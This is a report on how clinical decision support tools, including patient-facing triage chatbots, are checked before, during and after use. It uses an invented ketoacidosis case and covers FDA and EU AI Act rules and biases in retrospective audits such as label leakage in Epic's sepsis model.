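# Retrospective review and real-time oversight of clinical decision support

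## What clinical decision support does and when it can be checked

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician or a patient case-specific advice about diagnosis, treatment or the urgency of care. The earliest systems are more than forty years old, and clinicians still encounter CDS most often when ordering drugs. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that by 2017 more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic records with some form of CDS. *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US government's health-IT office (ONC), defines the term broadly enough to include order sets, patient summaries, reminders, diagnostic aids and tools that patients use themselves.

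Three examples show the range of clinical decision support. *A Quality Initiative Reducing Adverse Outcomes in Pediatric Patients with DKA* describes an emergency department where a doctor who enters an order to admit a child sees an alert with a link for ordering one last blood sugar check. An assistant that reads a clinician's free-text notes can suggest a diagnosis to consider or a risk to review. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) includes this use in its survey of the field. A chatbot can take a patient's own account of their symptoms and advise how soon to seek care. This is triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The most serious error in triage is under-triage, which sends someone to slower or lesser care than they need.

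The doctor who sees the alert can ignore it and has the child in the department. The clinician using the note-reading assistant has usually met the patient. There may be no clinician between a chatbot and its user. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, observe that patients typically choose and use such systems before any professional review and without oversight from a hospital or clinic. One of their examples is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026.

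### How the software arrives at its advice

The emergency department's alert follows a written rule. It appears when a doctor is entering an admission order for a child who has a current order for continuous insulin. Without the insulin order, it does not appear, whatever the child's condition. People can read and debate a rule like this before it is used with any patient. The same is true of AHRQ's example, a warning against a drug to which the patient has a documented allergy, though this warning will miss undocumented allergies.

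*A Machine Learning Model for Risk Stratification of Postdiagnosis Diabetic Ketoacidosis Hospitalization* describes a risk score built from the records of 1,787 children with type 1 diabetes. The model uses a collection of decision trees, trained on 44 routinely recorded items, to predict which children will later be hospitalized with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions whose answers raise or lower a running total. Training adds the trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. The final total is the child's risk score, and it becomes advice only when someone picks a threshold above which, say, a nurse phones the family. A lower threshold misses fewer children but causes more needless calls.

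A large language model, the kind of program behind most current chatbots, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the patient's message and the words already written. It has no written rule that type 1 diabetes plus vomiting means an emergency, although the training text may well have made that answer likely. Two descriptions of the same illness can therefore get different answers. Developers can test the model on many cases in advance, but they cannot test everything patients will type, so they must rely more on checks made during or after use.

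### One patient with early ketoacidosis

Diabetic ketoacidosis develops when the body has far too little insulin. Tissues cannot take up glucose properly, so the body breaks down fat instead, and the liver turns the fatty acids into ketones, which make the blood acidic. *Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes* (Umpierrez, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a consensus report for American and European diabetes societies, lists infection and missed insulin as the most common triggers. Thirst and frequent urination are typical signs, and more than half of patients have nausea, vomiting or abdominal pain. In a mild case, the patient is alert and the blood's pH is just under 7.30. In a severe case, the pH is below 7.0, and the patient may be in a stupor or coma and needs intensive care.

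Treatment is mainly fluids, insulin and potassium. With appropriate care, fewer than 1% of patients die. But Umpierrez and colleagues cite hospital death rates of 26% to 41.3% in sub-Saharan Africa, and think delayed diagnosis and treatment may be a reason. They report that the time from first symptoms to acute illness ranges from hours to a few days. The metabolic disturbance itself usually develops in less than 24 hours, according to *Ketoacidosis and SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a narrative review.

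Marta, an invented patient, is 29 and has type 1 diabetes. She has had a stomach bug since Monday and has skipped two doses of insulin because she was hardly eating. On Tuesday evening she tells a chatbot that she is thirsty, is urinating often and feels sick, and that her glucose meter reads 17 mmol/l. She doesn't mention the missed insulin. The chatbot's answer is calm and clear, but it advises her to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when she needs to go to an emergency department that night. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), ChatGPT Health gave the same advice for an early ketoacidosis case in 5 of 16 runs with laboratory values and in none of 16 runs with symptoms alone.

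| When | What happens | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 20:00 | Marta types her symptoms | Live supervision |
| 20:01 | The chatbot produces its advice | Approval before release; live supervision |
| 20:01, or later if a clinician must sign it off | The advice reaches Marta | Live supervision, with a correction on the spot |
| Tuesday night to Wednesday midday | She books an appointment for Thursday, sips water and goes to bed | Contact inside the intervention window |
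| Wednesday afternoon and evening | She vomits, breathes deeply and grows drowsy | Contact, for as long as the window stays open |
| Wednesday 23:00 | An ambulance takes her to hospital, which records severe ketoacidosis | Retrospective review, from here on |
| The following weeks | Her case becomes one of many thousands | Surveillance of pooled data |

### What each check can still change

In this report, real-time oversight means any check that can still change the advice or what the patient does with it. It includes approval before release, live supervision and contact within the intervention window.

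Approval before release requires a clinician to read, edit and authorise the advice before the patient receives it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built such a system at Google. Their AI takes the patient's history by text chat, while a second program screens every reply and removes any individual medical advice. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician sees the transcript, note and draft message on one screen, makes any needed edits, and either authorises the message or opts for a follow-up consultation.

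Vedadi and colleagues call this "asynchronous oversight", since the physician need not be present during the chat. Despite the name, the check happens before the patient receives any advice, so the physician can still change all of it. In Marta's case, the physician could change the draft to tell her to go to hospital at once. But review can take time. If her draft waits in a queue until noon on Wednesday, sixteen hours will have passed in an illness that may take less than 24 to develop. The check also works only if the physician notices the mistake, and a fluent draft encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

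In live supervision, a clinician watches the interaction as it happens and can stop or correct it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement when 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice talked to Google's system AMIE, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician followed each chat through a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt for any of four reasons: an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, serious distress over the AI, a potential for clinical harm, or the patient's request to stop. Marta's advice would have met the third, though she should not have been in the study, because clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care. Live supervision requires one physician for every conversation, so it suits a first trial better than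 a service with millions of users.

When the chat ended, the same physician spoke to the patient on the video call and corrected any errors. By then the patient had seen the advice but had had little chance to act on it. The intervention window lasts from when the advice is given until correcting it can no longer prevent the harm, and this conversation fell at the very start of it. Later contact, such as a nurse's call at breakfast or a message asking whether Marta has vomited and giving her a number to ring, can still change what she does after seeing the advice.

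How long the window lasts depends on the illness and on which harm is to be prevented. A call on Wednesday morning would probably not spare Marta a trip to hospital, but it might well spare her intensive care. A call at ten that night might still save her life, but do little else for her. A nurse who reviews the previous day's chats every afternoon would be in time for a patient asking about a changing mole, but may well be late for Marta. The wait that the chatbot recommended was itself longer than her illness typically takes to develop.

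Retrospective review examines an interaction after the advice has been given, usually too late to change what the patient does. It can still improve Marta's later care, for instance if somebody explains to her how to manage insulin during an illness. Developers can also use the findings to rewrite the instructions before the next patient uses the chatbot. But reviewers need to know what happened to Marta, and her pH measurement is in the hospital's record while the chatbot's operator holds the transcript. If she never opens the chatbot again, she is lost to follow-up, meaning that her outcome is unknown because contact with her ended. The operator can't tell whether she recovered or died from a transcript that ends with a polite thank-you.

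The terms "sampled review" and "automated reviewer" describe how much is checked and who checks it, and neither has a fixed place in the table. Sampled review is human review of a chosen fraction of interactions, which tends to shrink as a system gains clinical autonomy. An automated reviewer is a second AI system that scores or flags the outputs of the first. It can be used for real-time oversight, if it can hold back Marta's answer in the second before release, or for retrospective review, if it is run over last month's transcripts.

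Surveillance of pooled data tracks rates rather than individual cases, such as the share of people with diabetes who reach hospital within three days of being told to wait. It can detect a slow decline in accuracy that no single transcript would reveal. The findings can justify retraining the system or withdrawing it for some group of patients, but they come too late to help the patients whose cases are already in the data.

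Most of these checks are easier to arrange when the software is part of a care system. Clinical context means the patient's record, the local protocols and the available care, as opposed to the words typed into the system. Marta's record would have shown that she depends on insulin, and perhaps an earlier admission for ketoacidosis. Embedded guidance is advice delivered inside the care system, with access to that context and a route to a clinician. On a hospital ward, clinicians are close at hand. *Electronic Health Record–Based Decision-Making Support in Inpatient Diabetes Management* describes order sets for ketoacidosis that cover fluids, potassium and the timing of blood tests, and Umpierrez and colleagues recommend a glucose reading every one to two hours and further blood tests every four hours. Bad advice about an inpatient's insulin is therefore soon followed by a measurement that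 may expose it. At home, Marta has her glucose meter and a chatbot that will not contact her unless it was built to.

### Protecting a patient and evaluating a system

A study can establish whether Marta was protected without establishing whether the chatbot is safe for people in general, and vice versa. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its framework for human oversight. Real-time oversight means halting or overriding a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases, often over days or weeks, and changing the system or the way people work with it to prevent future harm.

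Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously slow advice in 1 conversation out of 200. Reviewers who read 1,000 old transcripts and recognise every error will find about five. This gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but it comes too late to help those five patients. If a physician instead oversees each of the 1,000 conversations and catches every error in time, the chatbot's advice harms no one. However, those outcomes reflect the chatbot and the physician together, so they don't show how safe the chatbot is alone. Its error rate can still be estimated only if the physicians logged each time they stepped in.

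A small sample can also fail to reveal a serious risk. If each patient has a risk p of harm, the chance that n patients all come through unharmed is (1 − p)^n. A system that harms 3% of patients, which would be a terrible record for triage advice, still has about a 5% chance of harming none of 100 patients.

The word "prospective" causes some of the confusion. In a prospective study, researchers fix their plan and enrol patients before anyone knows the outcomes, but they don't have to assign anyone to intervene. They could recruit a thousand people like Marta, let the chatbot advise them and phone a week later to ask how they are. The study would be prospective but have no real-time oversight.

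Hospitals already run silent trials of AI. *Artificial intelligence in context* explains that in these trials the AI runs within the hospital's working systems without affecting patient care. Nobody at the bedside sees its output, so patients are neither harmed by its mistakes nor helped by its correct warnings. Such trials can provide valuable evidence about the system, but many don't report everything a clinician would want to know. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and kept 75. Nearly all of those reported technical measures, such as how well a model's scores separate patients with a condition from patients without it. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at the scene found to be true of the patient.

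## Why most checks happen after the interaction: surveys of practice and the rules

Research on how hospitals monitor clinical AI comes mostly from radiology, where most of the approved products are. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) counts 1,016 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2024, 777 of them for radiology. These programs may mark a possible fracture or move an urgent scan up the queue. A radiologist normally reads the scan too, so the patient already has a timely human check. In this research, monitoring means finding out whether the program still works as well as it did when the hospital adopted it. Marta, however, was alone with her chatbot, and for someone in her position the operator's monitoring may be the only check.

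### What hospitals do once the software is running

Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. The team had approached 36 people with known experience of AI or an interest in it, so the interviewees were probably better informed about AI than most radiologists. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early validation and had not reached routine use. Much of what the interviewees described was therefore initial testing, which they saw as a possible basis for later monitoring.

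The usual method was to compare the program's output on past scans with the radiologist's written report, which was treated as the correct answer. This is simple but slow. In one project, radiologists added a structured code to each chest X-ray report to make the comparison easier. Some departments let staff save odd cases to a shared folder or report them through a QR code, and a local lead reviewed them from time to time. One American radiologist used language-processing software to read the reports and list where they disagreed with the program, which left far fewer cases for people to check. Programs that measure anatomy, such as the outline of the heart, were checked more immediately, because a professional reviewed each measurement and corrected it where necessary.

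Larger surveys had similar results, though they are older. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals were using FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

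The published evidence is thin even when researchers look beyond radiology. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to the end of February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after its development. The team screened 628 records, read 153 articles in full and kept 18. Only some of the 18 followed a system in live use. The rest included silent trials, methods for detecting change, tests before deployment and studies of how hospitals organise oversight. The evidence from live use came mainly from rich countries and leaned towards radiology, and the studies of large language models all tested the models before deployment. The review did not systematically search regulators' databases or hospitals' internal reports, so some hospitals may well be monitoring carefully without publishing the results in a journal.

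Studies of particular settings have similar gaps. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that only two of the studies it covered (18.2%) had planned structured monitoring of adverse events. Those two relied mainly on patient-reported side effects and standard questionnaires, which are poor at catching wrong advice. None of the reviewed studies recorded how often clinicians accepted or overrode the software. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that 8 of 20 studies had evaluated a tool in a live or prospective setting, most of them at a single centre.

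*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. This does not establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". A paper about building and launching a system may have been written too early to cover later oversight, and a doctor can disregard bad advice at the bedside without any formal mechanism. However, none of the 12 studies describes how that doctor's objection would reach the people who maintain the software.

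### Why the check comes late

Most checks happen after the interaction partly because the true diagnosis often takes time to establish. Nobody can score a program's sepsis warnings, for example, until someone has worked out which patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Validation is not enough*, a study of how deployed systems deteriorate, puts this delay at days to weeks because the diagnosis comes from medical coding or chart review. Transfers to intensive care are visible within hours or days, but they also depend on each hospital's policy. Some signals arrive sooner, such as how often the program raises an alert, how much of its input is missing and how quickly staff respond. If alerts double overnight, something has probably changed, but the count doesn't identify the patients who received bad advice.

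The delay is a good reason to score a system late, but a much weaker reason to leave an individual patient unchecked. A nurse who read Marta's message at five past eight could ask about missed insulin and send her to hospital without knowing her blood pH.

A shortage of staff is harder to overcome. Suppose a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a day and a clinician needs three minutes to read each one. Reading them all takes 500 hours, or more than 60 clinicians working eight-hour shifts. A 1% sample takes five hours. The people Chow and colleagues interviewed mentioned lack of time and resources more than any other difficulty, and one radiologist had done the work "voluntarily without getting paid". Some departments had added an on-screen button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. Several interviewees doubted its value, because busy colleagues skip it and those who use it tend to click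 on the errors and ignore the normal results. Another pointed out that vendors sell AI as a way to reduce radiologists' workload, but an extra click for every scan adds to it.

Reviewing old records is convenient because software can save every input and output automatically, and reviewers can read them when they have time. A slow review does not delay care, whereas a slow approval could keep a patient waiting for hours. Hospitals can therefore start a retrospective review without changing how anyone delivers care, which is seldom possible with live supervision or approval before release.

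Privacy rules also favor checking after the interaction. The company that made the software may be best placed to investigate an error, but the hospital holds the patient's data and may not be allowed to share it. Two of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed named data-sharing approval as an obstacle, and one called it the biggest challenge in setting up monitoring.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a way round this at two large NHS trusts. Their platform analyses X-rays on each hospital's own network and sends only pooled, non-identifiable results to a central dashboard. Some of the researchers, including the first author, work for the company that makes the platform. The team ran two commercial AI programs on stored chest X-rays to simulate routine use, and concluded that this kind of real-time monitoring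 is feasible. Here "real-time" means that the dashboard updates as X-rays come through. It would warn a hospital that a program's behaviour was changing, but it would protect a particular patient only if someone acted on the warning before that patient's treatment went wrong.

The same study shows that even easily collected records need someone to manage them. The platform kept its raw data for 30 days. At one trust, the researchers extracted the data after the 30 days had passed, so they could report two of their three kinds of monitoring only for the other trust.

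Incident reporting has a different weakness. Hospitals and manufacturers developed it around equipment that fails visibly, such as a pump that stops or a wire that breaks, but wrong advice can look just like right advice. Marta's chatbot did not crash or display an error message, and she had no reason to complain about it on Tuesday night. By the time she reached hospital, staff might not have known she had used one. Chow and colleagues found that radiologists had no agreed definition of an "AI adverse event" and no clear procedure for reporting one, whereas doctors have long had an established way to report harm from a drug.

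Recall figures show what the reporting system catches. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study in JAMA Health Forum of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events, and about 43% of all recalls came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, ahead of delays and loss of function, so reports sometimes expose wrong answers as well as breakdowns. But a recall requires someone to notice a fault and trace it to the device, so some of the other 890 devices may have made errors that nobody has connected with the software.

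It is also often unclear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for this lack of clear responsibility, which exists even though the law addresses the matter. Most of the radiologists in the interview study thought that hospitals and vendors should share the work, but one said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback.

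### What reviewers can find only in many cases

Besides being convenient, retrospective review can reveal faults that a clinician handling a single case cannot see. A study that El Arab and colleagues included linked variation in an imaging program's false alarms to the make of scanner and to flaws in the images. A radiologist cannot tell from one false alarm whether the scanner contributed to it, but someone who sorts several thousand past results by manufacturer can quickly see the pattern. The hospital can then adjust the program or warn the staff who use that scanner.

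Unfairness can be just as hard to see in a single case. Agyei discusses a well-known algorithm that used the cost of care to judge which patients needed extra help. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave them lower scores. Each score followed correctly from the data, and a doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little reason to question it. Researchers found the problem by comparing the health of Black and white patients who had the same score.

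Slow change is another example. Luis and colleagues used a cumulative sum chart, which detects when a program starts to report a finding too often or too rarely. For each X-ray, a statistical model estimates the probability p of a positive result from the patient's age and sex. The chart then compares two explanations, that the program is behaving as before or that the odds of a positive result have doubled. Each positive result raises a running total by ln(2/(1 + p)), and each negative result lowers it by ln(1 + p).

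If p is 0.1, a positive result adds about 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracts about 0.10. With one positive in every ten X-rays, as expected, the total tends to fall. With two in ten, it rises by about 0.43 for every ten X-rays until it crosses a limit and the chart signals. Luis and colleagues set the limit so that a stable program would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm. In their data, most findings stayed stable. The method is much faster than waiting for outcomes because it doesn't require the true diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether extra positive results are mistakes or a real rise in disease.

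They also tracked the people using the software. Four readers at each trust reviewed AI results in ten sessions over three months, accepting or rejecting each one. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues think the rise suggests growing automation bias, but the readers may instead have learned when the program was right. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A supervisor watching any single decision would not have seen the rise at all.

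Hospitals can use findings like these when preparing to introduce later systems. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS trust built a checklist for future AI projects from problems that had recurred in its earlier ones. The trust drew partly on cases in which a fracture-detection program's results had differed from clinicians' judgments. It is harder to determine how well record reviews can measure harm, because the records omit much of what happens to patients.

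### What the US rules require

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software is exempt from US regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as a patient's record, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

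The FDA explained how it interprets these conditions in guidance revised in January 2026. Software for time-critical decisions does not qualify for the exemption, since a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. Software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify either, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. An assistant that suggests diagnoses to a doctor, with its reasons, may therefore be exempt, while a chatbot intended to tell patients like Marta whether to go to hospital would count as a device. The FDA also relaxed its approach in the revision, and does not plan to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

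For exempt software, it is up to the clinician to catch a mistake before the advice is acted on. The law requires that clinicians can review the advice, but it does not require anyone to confirm that they did. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises law professor Nicholson Price's argument that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation and use it safely. Price wants policymakers to reduce that reliance. His objection is strongest when the clinician is rushed, and the FDA partly concedes it in its position on time-critical software.

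Device status brings more obligations, but most apply before a product is marketed or after harm occurs. A manufacturer must generally report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused within 30 days of learning about it. Regulators often authorise devices with little evidence from patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared up to December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Hospitals therefore have to learn much about a device's effect on patients after they start using it.

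### What the EU rules require

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that AI in a medical device falls into this class if an outside body must assess the device before sale. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk, including emergency call assessment and emergency patient triage. A general chatbot is harder to classify because the same model may only have to be disclosed as AI when it does clerical work, but become regulated device software when it gives advice about a particular patient.

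Whether device law applies therefore depends largely on who decides what a product is for. If the manufacturer's description is decisive, a disclaimer that the software is "merely advisory" could keep it outside device law. Khan and Saeed prefer to ask whether the software foreseeably influences decisions about individual patients, whatever its label says. They present this as their own reading of an unsettled point of law.

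Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This rule covers what the system must make possible in real time, but it does not require a clinician to approve each piece of advice. The Act does require such approval for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but legislators did not extend that requirement to medicine.

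Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance after sale, throughout each system's lifetime. This monitoring is mainly retrospective, though a provider that did it quickly enough might catch some problems while patients could still benefit. Khan and Saeed point out a problem for products built on someone else's language model. If the model's developer retrains it, a triage tool may start to rank patients differently even though its seller has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed would treat this as a substantial change that requires a new assessment, but official standards have not yet settled this.

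Neither article yet binds makers of medical AI. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the date for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. Until the new dates, existing EU device law applies, with its own rules on surveillance after sale and reporting serious incidents.

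| Rule | What it requires | Check in time or report afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for CDS | A clinician can review the basis for the advice | In time, if the clinician does so |
| US device reporting | The manufacturer reports deaths and serious injuries | Afterwards |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (devices: from August 2028) | People can oversee, override and stop the system during use | In time, if someone is watching |
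| EU AI Act, Article 72 (devices: from August 2028) | The provider collects and analyses performance data | Mainly afterwards |

Professional bodies have asked for more frequent checks than these laws do. According to Chow and colleagues, several international radiology societies prefer continuous monitoring and recommend re-evaluating each AI model at least once a year. Some of the radiologists they interviewed wanted the frequency to depend on the risk, with much closer monitoring for a program that helps manage strokes. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of the field, also bases the timing of human review on risk. An audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, but decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks before anyone acts on them. On that view, a hospital could safely review a chatbot's appointment reminders at the end of the month but would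 need to check its advice to Marta that same evening.

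## What reviews of past records can and cannot show

A record review compares a system's advice with what later happened to the patient. Hospitals keep these records to treat patients and bill for the treatment, not to evaluate software, so a reviewer can do every calculation correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. This problem is well documented for software that predicts sepsis in hospital patients.

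### Predictions that follow the clinician's lead

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of such scores with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

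Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on close to 40,000 admissions to their own hospital and found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients developed sepsis during their stay. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap largely to how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh thought Epic had therefore trained the model to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. He did not think Epic had miscalculated.

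Clinicians often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria for it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate the model remained when they ignored scores from after treatment began. They used 77,582 admissions to the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that someone suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The team used each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, and repeated the analysis with three different cut-offs.

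| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital that looked only at the first row would think it had a good model. The last row covers the situation where a warning would be most useful, and the model did no better than guessing in that situation. Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score, and the model would then appear to have predicted sepsis when the doctor already suspected it.

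Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because there is also less information early in a hospital stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off earlier, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

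The same thing can happen with a chatbot. If Marta had typed that her diabetes nurse wanted her to go to hospital, and the chatbot had agreed, a reviewer might well credit the chatbot with spotting the emergency.

Later studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model were no more encouraging. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, where the median alert came zero minutes before sepsis began. By then Epic had released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. It adds up the outputs of decision trees, much as the diabetes risk score does. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, or 0.80 to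 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs, depending on the health system.

So the 2024 finding applies to the first version, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025. With the second version's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues had to leave out patients who met the criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

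A cut-off at the first order is a sensible remedy, but an order is an imperfect sign of suspicion. A nurse may have worried for hours before anyone ordered a test, and a doctor may order a lactate test without suspecting much. The definition of sepsis is another problem. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which in record studies count an infection only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated is therefore counted as not having had it, although that patient had the most to gain from a warning. The recorded time of onset can also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

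### Alerts that prevent what they predicted

When an alert works, a clinician treats the patient and the predicted harm does not happen. An auditor who later compares alerts with outcomes sees an alert followed by no harm, just as with a false alarm. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call the treatments that cause this "confounding medical interventions".

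Suppose a system monitors 1,000 patients and raises an alert for 100 of them. Without extra treatment, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 40 of the other 900. Clinicians respond to the alerts and prevent deterioration in 45 of the 60.

| | If nobody had acted on the alerts | In the records afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, patient deteriorated | 60 | 15 |
| Alert, patient did not deteriorate | 40 | 85 |
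| No alert, patient deteriorated | 40 | 40 |
| No alert, patient did not deteriorate | 860 | 860 |
| Alerts that were correct | 60% | 15% |
| Deteriorating patients who had an alert | 60% | 27% |
| Patients without an alert who stayed well | 96% | 96% |

The audit counts the 45 harms that the system prevented as errors. If the clinicians had prevented none of them, the system's record would have looked four times as good. Of the three percentages, only the last is unaffected, because the alerts changed nothing for patients without an alert. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, produced the same effect in a simulation based on a published model. As they made treatment steadily more frequent and more effective, the model's measured accuracy fell steeply, although its predictions had not changed. They warn that a hospital could react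 by altering or abandoning a model that is saving lives.

Sepsis alerts may also bias an audit in the model's favour. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert may contribute to the diagnosis that is then used to count it as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study but think the effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals adopted the new model, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

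Ansari and colleagues derive a correction for the first kind of bias. Let P(D|A) be the share of patients with an alert who deteriorated, P(A) the share of all patients who had an alert, and CE the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the system caused. The share of alerts that would have been correct if nobody had acted on them is then

P(D|A) − CE / P(A).

In the example, the system lowered the overall rate from 10% to 5.5%, so CE is −0.045. The formula gives 0.15 + 0.045/0.10 = 0.60, the correct value. CE is hard to find because nobody can observe how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment and from how much more often clinicians gave it once the system was in use. The estimate will be wrong if clinicians chose whom to treat for reasons that are missing from the records. The method has also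 been tested only in simulations, and it applies only to systems that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, not to a sepsis score that changes every few minutes.

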